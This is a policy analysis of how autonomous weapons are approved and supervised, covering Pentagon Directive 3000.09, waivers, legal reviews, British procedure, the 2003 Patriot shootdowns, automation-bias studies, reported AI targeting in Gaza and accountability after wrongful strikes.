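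Hegseth argued for speed in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His argument has some merit, because soldiers do die while a useful weapon is still being tested. That trade may be worthwhile for a jammer or a better radio. But when a weapon selects its own targets, civilians and friendly troops bear part of the risk of a fault that testers missed.

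Outsiders can also see less of the results. On July 30, 2026, the office removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into a profile of American weaknesses. In a letter, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) replied that the law requires an unclassified version. The Pentagon's worry is valid, since an enemy could exploit knowing that a gun fails in fog. But it could withhold such details and still publish how many trials a weapon went through, who ran them and how many wrongful engagements were recorded.

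## Who approves an autonomous weapon today

In the United States, who decides whether an autonomous weapon is ready depends on what the weapon is for. The armed forces could install the airfield gun without asking the Pentagon's top officials, but they would need those officials' approval twice for a drone that hunts tanks by itself.

### Which weapons need senior review

The 2023 text of the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 starts from the rule that every autonomous weapon needs senior review, even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode. It then exempts four groups:

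- **Semi-autonomous weapons** with no autonomous mode, such as a missile that homes in on a ship an officer has picked.
- **Supervised weapons that defend people** on bases, ships or vehicles against fast or massed attacks, if they target only "materiel", meaning equipment.
- **Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels** on operations, also only against equipment.
- **Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force** against equipment, such as some jammers.

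The exemptions used to be narrower. The Department of Defense's 2012 version covered supervised weapons defending manned bases and vehicles, as long as they did not select humans as targets. It had no exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles.

A tank or a patrol boat is equipment even when there are people inside. On a plain reading of that addition, a supervised gun on an uncrewed boat could therefore sink a crewed one to protect a machine, and its developers would not need senior review. The attack on the uncrewed boat would not have to be fast or massed. The case for automatic ship defence is that sailors would die while someone approved a shot, which does not apply to a boat without a crew.

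Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, as calling the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". That description understates the change to this exemption.

The armed service developing a weapon first judges whether it needs review. If the service considers the weapon exempt, it is supposed to record that conclusion under Pentagon rules, before development and again before fielding. It can also ask a working group of officials for advice. But the directive doesn't expressly require anyone outside the service to confirm the conclusion, so a wrong classification could keep a weapon away from the people who would have spotted the mistake.

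### Two rounds of approval

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | The weapon, training and procedures have been shown to allow it |
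| Risk | The weapon can keep to the intended time and area, and its design accounts for risks to non-targets | Safety and security measures are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | There are plans for realistic tests, including enemy action | Realistic tests are complete, and engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

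All three officials must agree. The vice chairman is the country's second-highest military officer, and the under secretaries are civilians appointed by the president. None of them is independent of the defence secretary.

The first review comes fairly late. For most weapons, formal development begins only after engineers finish a preliminary design, and Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology work. Engineers can therefore build and test an experimental weapon before senior officials approve it. The second review is harder to avoid, because the directive treats any operational use as fielding, even if the service calls the weapon a prototype.

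A recent audit raises doubts about whether developers are ready to meet such conditions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's 300-plus AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

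Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so the audit doesn't show that anyone fielded an autonomous weapon improperly. But the directive requires autonomous weapons that use AI to comply with the department's responsible AI strategy, and by February the office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

### Waivers

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials named in the table can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define urgency or set a maximum duration for the waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts this among the significant loopholes carried over from the 2012 version.

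The waiver removes the requirements for senior approval, but the directive separately requires the armed services to test their weapons and review their legality, and the waiver clause doesn't mention those duties. Even so, it's possible that nobody outside the service would check whether the tests were good enough.

Congress has since added some scrutiny through *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. It requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration. The committees can then question the waiver, but soldiers may already have been using the weapon for a month.

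An army under attack may well need a new weapon before three senior officials can review it. But a waiver of their review could expire after, say, 60 days unless the deputy secretary renewed it, and the officials could complete the review in that time.

### Human judgement without a definition

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require prior approval for every shot. Horowitz said in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text does not use the phrase either.

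Yet in June 2026, a Pentagon official cited the directive as maintaining that "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That misdescribes the directive, which expressly covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. The statement might be true in the looser sense that a person still has to activate the weapon, but that sense would also cover landmines.

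The directive does require that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch objects that the directive never defines this phrase. The Pentagon answers that the vagueness is deliberate. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

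The Pentagon has good reason to avoid a rigid definition of "appropriate". A rule strict enough for a tank-hunting drone would make a ship's missile defence useless, and a rule loose enough for the ship would allow far too much on land. Courts also work with vague words such as "reasonable", but they publish their decisions, so people can learn over time what counts as reasonable. The Pentagon doesn't publish its senior reviews, so outsiders can't learn what its officials have accepted as appropriate, and a developer may have only the working group to ask. Publishing a few anonymised decisions would answer much of the objection to the vague wording without requiring a rigid definition.

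### What is known about past reviews

No autonomous weapon is publicly known to have passed senior review. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. In August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert told DefenseScoop that the process had started but that the details were classified. A spokesperson refused to discuss any particular weapon or say why.

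The 2019 statement could mean that the United States was cautious, that its autonomous weapons were all exempt, or that the services described borderline weapons as semi-autonomous. Just Security notes that there have been no reports of American forces deploying an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but that the Pentagon has not directly said that they haven't.

*Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a section of the previous year's defence act, requires officials to give Congress a yearly list of the lethal autonomous weapons they have approved, refused, exempted by waiver or begun to review. The first list was due by December 31, 2025, and was supposed to cover earlier years too. The report must be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, and it doesn't appear to be public.

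The refusals would be the most informative part. If officials have approved every weapon they reviewed, the services may be submitting only good ones, or the review may rarely stop anything.

### The missing update

President Trump's order of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive. As of December 6, 2026, the latest public version still appeared to be the one from 2023.

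The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a text without publishing it. It published the 2012 and 2023 versions, but secrecy is plausible because it kept its April 2026 targeting doctrine from the public. By law, it must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why.

The order, White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives mixed signals about what the update should do. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI rigorously and make sure that people can monitor and correct it. It doesn't say whether senior review is one of the unnecessary barriers. (It also tells agencies to make sure that no supplier can disable an AI system the military depends on.)

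Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May that the policy "absolutely needs updating". His reasons included the enemy's capabilities and lessons from the war with Iran, and he said the policy should account for different levels of risk, according to Navy Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). Risk levels could improve the policy, because a system for clearing mines doesn't need the same scrutiny as one that attacks vehicles near a town. But officials could also use them to exempt more weapons, so the effect depends heavily on who assigns the levels.

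In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse how changes might endanger American troops. He asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, and warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident that led an ally to deny the United States access to its bases or airspace. Horowitz was less worried, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons and that the existing text was written to adapt to new technology.

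The president also ordered yearly reviews of the directive. The first update took a decade, which is far too long for a policy about software. But weapons usually take more than a year to develop, so rules that change every year are hard for developers to follow. An update should state whether a weapon approved under the old text needs a new approval.

### Legal review

A weapon that is exempt from senior review still needs a legal review. More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, and Article 36 requires them to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its policy requires similar reviews. Under Directive 3000.09, these reviews must cover domestic and international law, and a military service must also review modifications to existing weapons.

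The legal review of an autonomous weapon can be no better than the testing behind it. A lawyer reviewing a rifle can mostly look at what the bullet does to the body, but a lawyer reviewing an autonomous weapon also has to know how the software selects targets and how often it gets them wrong. If the developer tested the weapon only in sunny weather, the lawyer can't conclude much about whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians on a winter battlefield, and using it there would be unlawful if it can't.

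The reviewer's answer should often be conditional. A tank-hunting drone may be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful near farms with large machinery. The reviewer can record this as a restriction, but the restriction helps only if it reaches the officer who launches the drone.

Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international inspector checks the result. Only a minority of states are known to have a standing review procedure. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their findings, and most don't, partly because an enemy could learn from a review how the weapon works. A state that buys a weapon might rely on the seller's review, even though it plans to use the weapon in a different place and against a different enemy.

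States also tend to treat the legal review as a single step before a weapon enters service. This works for a rifle, which doesn't change much afterwards. But when a weapon receives new software every month, someone has to decide which updates need another review, and the engineers who write an update may be the only people who know how much it changes. The military could have a lawyer check every change to the target-selection software, which would usually be quick.

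A legal review establishes whether a weapon can be used lawfully under the expected conditions. Even after a perfect review, the commander must still judge whether each attack is lawful.

### Britain's procedure

Britain has no equivalent of the Pentagon's senior review. Its main legal check is the Article 36 review, which it has had to conduct since it ratified the protocol in 1998. Military lawyers from the navy, army and air force carry out these reviews at the defence ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre in Shrivenham. They can advise at several stages of a project, so they may catch a problem while it is still easy to fix. The ministry has published a description of the process, but not the individual reviews.

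In November 2024, the ministry issued a second set of rules, a directive called JSP 936, which covers military AI in general. It requires each part of the ministry to put a senior officer in charge of responsible AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks as well as safety and legality, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. Unlike the American directive, JSP 936 also applies to software that isn't part of a weapon, such as a program that ranks targets.

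Britain has no official definition of an autonomous weapon. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt one, and the government declined. One advantage of having no definition is that developers cannot avoid Britain's legal review by showing that a weapon is semi-autonomous, because the review covers every new weapon. American developers can avoid senior review this way.

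In Britain, people outside the ministry cannot easily tell who accepted the risk of letting a weapon choose its own targets. The American directive names the officials who must approve a tank-hunting drone, and Congress can call them to a hearing. For the same drone in Britain, procurement officials, military lawyers and the officer responsible for AI would share the decision. Ministers answer to parliament for all of it, but they may never have made a separate decision about autonomy.

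The two countries' standards also differ less than their procedures. The Cove, an Australian Army professional development site, identifies three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. Britain's formulation is "context-appropriate human involvement". Under its 2022 policy, a person can supervise the weapon as it operates, or people can control it through limits set beforehand. Both the British and American wordings could permit a weapon to attack without anyone approving the target.

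Britain could require a named official to approve any weapon that selects its own targets, and the United States could require someone outside the developing service to confirm each exemption. Neither change would need a new treaty or reveal how a weapon works.

### Faster approval for weapons against drones

Defense Secretary Hegseth signed the Pentagon's latest reform of approvals, a memorandum on weapons that stop drones, on September 28, 2026, and the Pentagon announced it four days later. Many of these weapons are probably exempt from senior review, because they either leave the choice of target to an operator or defend a base against equipment while an operator supervises. The exempt weapons need only the ordinary approvals, which Hegseth wants to speed up.

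The memorandum changes the process in several ways:

- Interim or time-bound approvals let troops use a weapon while the longer paperwork continues, if tests indicate a manageable risk.
- If another service or agency has already tested or cleared the same equipment for the same use, officials must draw on that work. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* says this extends to individual components and safety measures.
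- Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and share them with other parts of the department.
- If an official hasn't acted on a request within 30 days, the person who made it must notify Hegseth's office.

Much of this is sensible. A base commander with unidentified drones overhead shouldn't have to wait months for the air force to repeat a safety review that the army has already done on the same jammer. The target is usually a machine with nobody aboard, so a mistake is less likely to kill someone than a mistake by a weapon that attacks vehicles. The ten days start only when the lawyers have what they need, so they can insist on proper test data first. An interim approval with an end date is better than a permanent one based on the same thin evidence.

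Officials may wrongly treat two different situations as the same. Suppose the army tests a gun at an empty desert range, and the air force then installs an identical gun beside a busy city for the same purpose. Far more birds and friendly drones fly near the city, so a much larger share of the gun's alarms there will be false.

The memorandum allows for this in principle, since a service must repeat the safety review if a "material change" creates a new risk. But someone has to notice the change and be willing to cause a delay, and Hegseth has discouraged delays. According to Vincent, a corrected version dated November 5 requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

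Recording the danger of waiting is reasonable, because a drone can kill people while an official studies the file. The record should also include the danger of approving too soon and name the official who accepted that danger. Otherwise, until something goes wrong, careful officials will look worse than careless ones because only their delays are recorded.

Interim approvals could also become permanent in practice. If a six-month approval runs out before the final tests are ready, the easiest choice is to extend it, especially once a base depends on the weapon. The Pentagon could prevent this by allowing only one extension without new test results.

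The memorandum does not change the rules on operational use, according to the announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. These rules include the federal law that determines when the military may act against drones over certain sites in the United States. A commander might therefore receive a gun within weeks but still have no authority to fire it at a hobbyist's drone that strays over the site.

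## Supervising a system that may fire

Many of these permissions rely on someone watching the weapon. The exemption for guns that defend bases applies only if an operator supervises them, and under the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine, people would monitor actions that AI initiates. Supervision is worth little if the person watching can't recognise a wrongful shot in time to stop it.

To supervise a system that may fire, a person needs information, time, competence, the authority to refuse and a working stop control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) sets similar conditions for AI in general and adds that a person's decision must actually change what the system does.

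| What the supervisor needs | How it can fail | A sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows the label "missile" but not the radar data behind it | Supervisors can't explain afterwards why they agreed |
| Time | Many targets appear at once | Decisions take two or three seconds, even in hard cases |
| Competence | Training covers routine drills but not the software's typical mistakes | Supervisors miss false targets that examiners plant in an exercise |
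| Authority to refuse | Officers who hesitate get into trouble | Approval rates stay near 100% even when the software is known to be making mistakes |
| A stop that works | The stop command arrives too late, or the crew has switched off the alarm that should prompt it | Logs show silenced alarms, or shots fired after a stop order |

A high approval rate proves little by itself. If the software is right 99 times in 100, a careful officer should approve about 99% of its proposals. But if tests show that 5% of the proposals are wrong and the officer approves 99.8%, the officer catches at most one mistake in 25.

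Planting false targets is a more direct check. Airport security does this by inserting pictures of guns into X-ray images of luggage to see whether the screener notices. With an armed system, examiners would first have to make sure the weapon couldn't fire at whatever was really there.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A US Patriot air defence system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

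The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a Patriot crew that lacked much of what it needed to supervise the system. Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew couldn't see the wider air picture. They had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had little training in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

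Commanders then wanted a second check before each shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. In early April, radar interference caused a false ballistic missile to appear on the screen. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

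The standby setting was a working stop control. The officer who released it either didn't know or had forgotten that releasing it meant firing.

Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, had warned about such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper. The army was very pleased with the automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War, and then cut training and put less experienced crews in charge. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect a fully automated one.

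Better training would not fully solve the problem, because people are bad at watching a machine that hardly ever fails. The general in charge of air defence described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After 2003 the army taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events departed from the script.

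### How often people follow wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured automation bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

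People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people rely on it more than no knowledge does. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer was sometimes right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across all trials with AI advice in the easier rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjustment for differences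 such as age, sex and practice scores.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected *right* advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than blind trust. That figure looks doubtful. It is supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but it seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, even those in which the cadet agreed with the AI from the start. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, about four-ninths of them with AI advice, which makes roughly 524 trials, and the paper counts 516.

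The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is more convincing. Their training may explain it, though Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove this. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when many more people had seen AI make mistakes.

Supervisors of a real weapon would probably do worse than the cadets. The cadets had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and they judged ten aircraft, not a whole night's worth. The experiment also didn't test whether people notice a danger when the software gives no warning.

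An armed force could copy the most useful part of the design and have officers classify an object before the screen shows them the software's label. This takes a few seconds, but it means the officers judge the object independently of the software. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the best remedies for automation bias make people check the output themselves. An older review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies, so improving the software can make supervisors worse at catching its mistakes.

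### Forty tracks in two minutes

Even a well-trained officer needs time to check. The number of people required is roughly

operators needed = tracks × seconds per track ÷ seconds available

Suppose 40 tracks appear on the airfield gun's screens within two minutes, and a person has to judge each one. A single operator would have 3 seconds for each, enough to read a label and press a key. If properly checking the camera picture, course and flight plans takes 20 seconds per track, all 40 checks take 800 seconds, and the airfield needs seven operators to finish them in two minutes.

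At least seven people would have to be on duty, and they would be busy 95% of the time, which leaves little slack when tracks arrive close together. Nine would be busy about 74% of the time. Filling seven posts around the clock would take about 30 people working 40 hours a week. The airfield licence requires three supervisors, only one of whom watches the targets.

The load is realistic. FlightGlobal reports that the crew that shot down the Tornado was monitoring up to 50 tracks, although only a few would have needed a decision at once.

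The commander could add people, but trained operators are scarce, and seven people at separate screens can easily lose sight of the whole attack. Reducing the number of engagements often takes fewer resources. If closing the airspace removed half the tracks, four operators would be enough. The commander could also limit the gun to drones that threaten the most important buildings, and accept that some of the others will get through.

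An operator could also approve targets in groups, for example by making a single decision to approve 30 similar drones arriving together from the east. This saves a lot of time, but a friendly drone flying home could be among them. The operator should be able to remove individual tracks from the group, and any that join it later should need a new decision.

Finally, the commander can grant authority in advance, as the airfield licence does for drones that match a narrow description. If 34 of the 40 tracks match it and six don't, two operators have 40 seconds for each doubtful track. But nobody properly examines the other 34, so the safety of firing on them depends on the description and the tests. For a gun defending against uncrewed drones, this is probably the best of the four choices, provided officials don't claim a person checks every shot.

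Hawley accepts a similar arrangement against a mass ballistic missile attack, which could overwhelm operators who controlled the system too closely. The arrangement is much harder to justify when an army has time to slow down.

### Checking target lists in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers of a program called Lavender. Meyer (2024) writes in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled known militants, and that its list reportedly held up to 37,000 people at one point. The sources said officers spent only seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Utrecht University quotes one officer who reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human,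 apart from being a stamp of approval".

The officers reportedly knew that Lavender was right only about 90% of the time. If that means one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who weren't militants. Checking that a target is male wouldn't catch any of the men listed by mistake. The sources also said that the army tended to bomb these targets at home, so the officers weren't usually hurrying to stop an attack that was seconds away.

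The IDF rejected this account in its reply to the Guardian, denying that it uses AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm. Both accounts could be accurate, because the IDF mostly described its rules, while the officers described what they did.

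A later Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, found that vetting times varied more, from three minutes to five hours per recommended target. At the start of the war, the army reportedly cut the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from software or an analyst, so the commanders couldn't know when to be more sceptical.

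Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation when they say that early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. The investigation suggests that many checks took longer, but it also quotes a source who said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male, which can't take long. Some checks were probably serious and others nominal.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully assess the claims without access to the army's systems. If those systems log when an analyst opens a file and when they approve the target, an independent inspector could settle much of the dispute in a few days.

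### When communications fail

If the enemy jams the link to a drone, nobody can supervise it, so someone has to decide beforehand whether it will abort, return or continue within set limits.

A drone that aborts usually crashes or self-destructs, which could hurt people below or leave explosives in a field. A drone that returns carries its warhead back over friendly troops, perhaps without satellite navigation, and may lead the enemy to its launch site. If the drone continues, nobody can call off the attack.

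A weapon should never gain authority when it loses its link to the operator. If a drone needs an operator's approval for each target, it shouldn't start choosing targets when the signal drops. Otherwise the enemy could remove the human check by jamming the signal, and civilians near the target would bear the risk.

Continuing an attack can be reasonable if the operator has already approved the target and the drone will reach it within seconds. A person on foot moves about 25 metres in the 18 seconds that a drone with target lock may need for its final approach, but could walk more than 800 metres in ten minutes. The approval should therefore expire, and sooner for a lorry on a busy road than for a warship at sea.

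An engineer may have set the default years earlier without knowing where the drone would fly. The officer who launches it should have to confirm the setting for that mission, and the launch record should name that officer and state the time limit.

A crew can also have working controls but a poor link to headquarters. The battery that shot down the Tornado could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery. A Pentagon advisory panel, quoted by MIT Technology Review, warned that a Patriot battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone". After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to get permission.

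A compromise would be to let an isolated crew fire only at ballistic missiles. This would have saved the Tornado but not the F-18, because the system had reported a ballistic missile that wasn't there.

### Certifying people and machine together

Armed forces usually test the weapon and train the crew separately. They could instead certify the two together, with the same people using the same software version in the same control room. Similarly, airline pilots need a separate qualification for each type of large jet, and the United States licenses nuclear reactor operators for a particular plant.

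Examiners would run simulated raids and count both the wrongful shots the crew failed to stop and the attack drones that got through. Suppose the airfield gun's software wrongly selects 1 harmless object in 1,000. If the supervisors stop 80% of its mistakes, the combined error rate is 1 in 5,000. But if the blurred picture that misled the software also misleads the supervisors, they might stop only 20%, and the combined rate would be 1 in 1,250. Examiners should therefore test crews on mistakes the software has made, not on errors that are easy to spot.

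A crew can also be certified without being able to supervise the system well. Patriot crews had to be certified before 2003 too, but Hawley says their training aimed to get them into the duty rotation and rewarded rote drills. A better exam would need many surprises. Even if a crew stops all 30 mistakes in an exam, we can be only 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that it misses fewer than one in ten.

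The certificate would be expensive because it would have to lapse after a major software update or a change of crew. Hawley complains that the army already moves Patriot operators to other jobs before they become proficient. But without such a test, an official has no good basis for assuming that supervisors will catch the software's mistakes, and should judge the gun by its own error rate.

### A supervisor to take the blame

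Some critics suspect that a supervisor who can't realistically stop a weapon is there mainly to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Hawley says decision makers have accepted little more than "a warm body" at the controls as meeting the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control" of air defences.

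The two Patriot cases ended differently. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and that nobody was disciplined. In the F-18 case, an army board recommended reprimanding the officer who ordered the launchers to ready for failing to end the engagement once the missile was in the air. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

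*Warfare* concedes that blaming a person for a machine's unpredictable action may seem unfair, but argues that someone still chose to use the weapon, and that this person is a better candidate for blame than a tool. The argument is right but incomplete, because the person who chose automatic mode may not be the one at the screen.

A better reply is that the objection counts only against nominal supervision. If responsibility depends on a real ability to understand and intervene, as Liu and Xu hold, most of a nominal supervisor's responsibility moves up to whoever set the staffing, training and operating mode. Kahn and colleagues similarly trace errors to senior commanders when official procedures have staff trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

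Courts may divide legal blame differently, but an armed force could make the facts clear in advance by having the commander sign a record before each activation. The record would state how many tracks each supervisor is expected to handle and how long each check should take. If the commander has signed for one operator to check 40 tracks in two minutes, it will be hard to blame the operator alone.

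## Suspending the licence and answering for wrongful deaths

Suppose the airfield gun shoots down an air ambulance. The helicopter was flying straight at the gun, so the cameras captured little more than its nose. The software estimated that it was less than 4 m long and wide, matched it to a listed attack drone and displayed it as one for ten seconds. None of the three supervisors pressed stop, and the pilot, a nurse and a patient died.

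### Halting the gun and saving the evidence

Switching the gun off could get more people killed if the airfield is still under attack. The commander can instead require approval before each shot, so the base still has a defence. But if the gun fired after a stop order, nobody can trust its controls, and the crew should cut the power.

Evidence is easy to lose. A technician who restarts the computer may wipe its memory, and an engineer who installs a quick fix may overwrite the software that caused the mistake. The crew and the manufacturer are best placed to save the data, but the data may incriminate them. While the gun operates, it should therefore send copies of the data to an office outside the command.

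| What investigators need to find out | What the army must have recorded |
|---|---|
| What the object was | Raw radar and camera data, as well as the software's label |
| Why the software selected it | Software version, settings, target list, measurements and confidence scores |
| Whether the licence allowed the shot | The terms in force, the gun's position and the number of earlier shots |
| Whether a supervisor could have stopped it | What each screen displayed and when, every command, and any delay in the link |
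| Who let the gun operate | The commander's activation record, the staffing and the checks on the airspace |
| For a planned strike, where the target came from | The source and date of each piece of intelligence, any warnings, and whether software proposed or ranked the target |

Military records do not always show whether a strike used AI. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars reports that the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said machine learning had helped to identify them. US officials accepted that they had killed a student named Abdul-Rahman by mistake, and later sent a letter of condolence. But Central Command said it had "no way of knowing" whether that strike had used AI, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. A field for AI use in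 the strike record would have answered the question.

Attack drones are a harder case, because a drone that dives on its target usually destroys its own log, and the wreckage is often on the other side of the front. The operators can save whatever the drone transmitted, but if the enemy has jammed the link, they may have only the launch record.

### Who investigates

The American armed forces mostly investigate themselves. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* explains that officials first check whether US forces were operating near the reported harm at the time. If so, they assess whether an American operation "more likely than not" caused it. A commander can also appoint an officer to conduct an administrative investigation, taking statements, establishing what happened and recommending changes, discipline or payments to families. Any sign of a crime should go to military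 criminal investigators immediately.

A 2020 study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School reviewed more than 200 of these investigations. It found that the officers in charge too often lacked important training and that the military relied mainly on its own records, rarely seeking out witnesses or visiting the site. An officer investigating the airfield gun would also have to understand its software. If the only people who could explain it worked for the manufacturer, the investigation wouldn't be very independent.

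### The school in Minab

The Pentagon's investigation of the school strike in Minab, Iran, started well enough. On March 13, 2026, two weeks after the strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command, which had carried out the attack, would lead the investigation. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*.

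Almost nine months later, the Pentagon does not appear to have shared its report on the school strike. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials meant to wait until after the elections at the earliest. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon publicly maintained that the investigation was continuing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committees the final report within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline by not declaring the investigation complete. A deadline counted from the day of the strike would be harder to avoid.

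Most of the public account comes from unnamed officials involved in the investigation, whom Bloomberg interviewed for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. An analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The pace of the campaign left staff little time for checks. Hegseth had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site.

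The UN's fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports the mission's view that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The US State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

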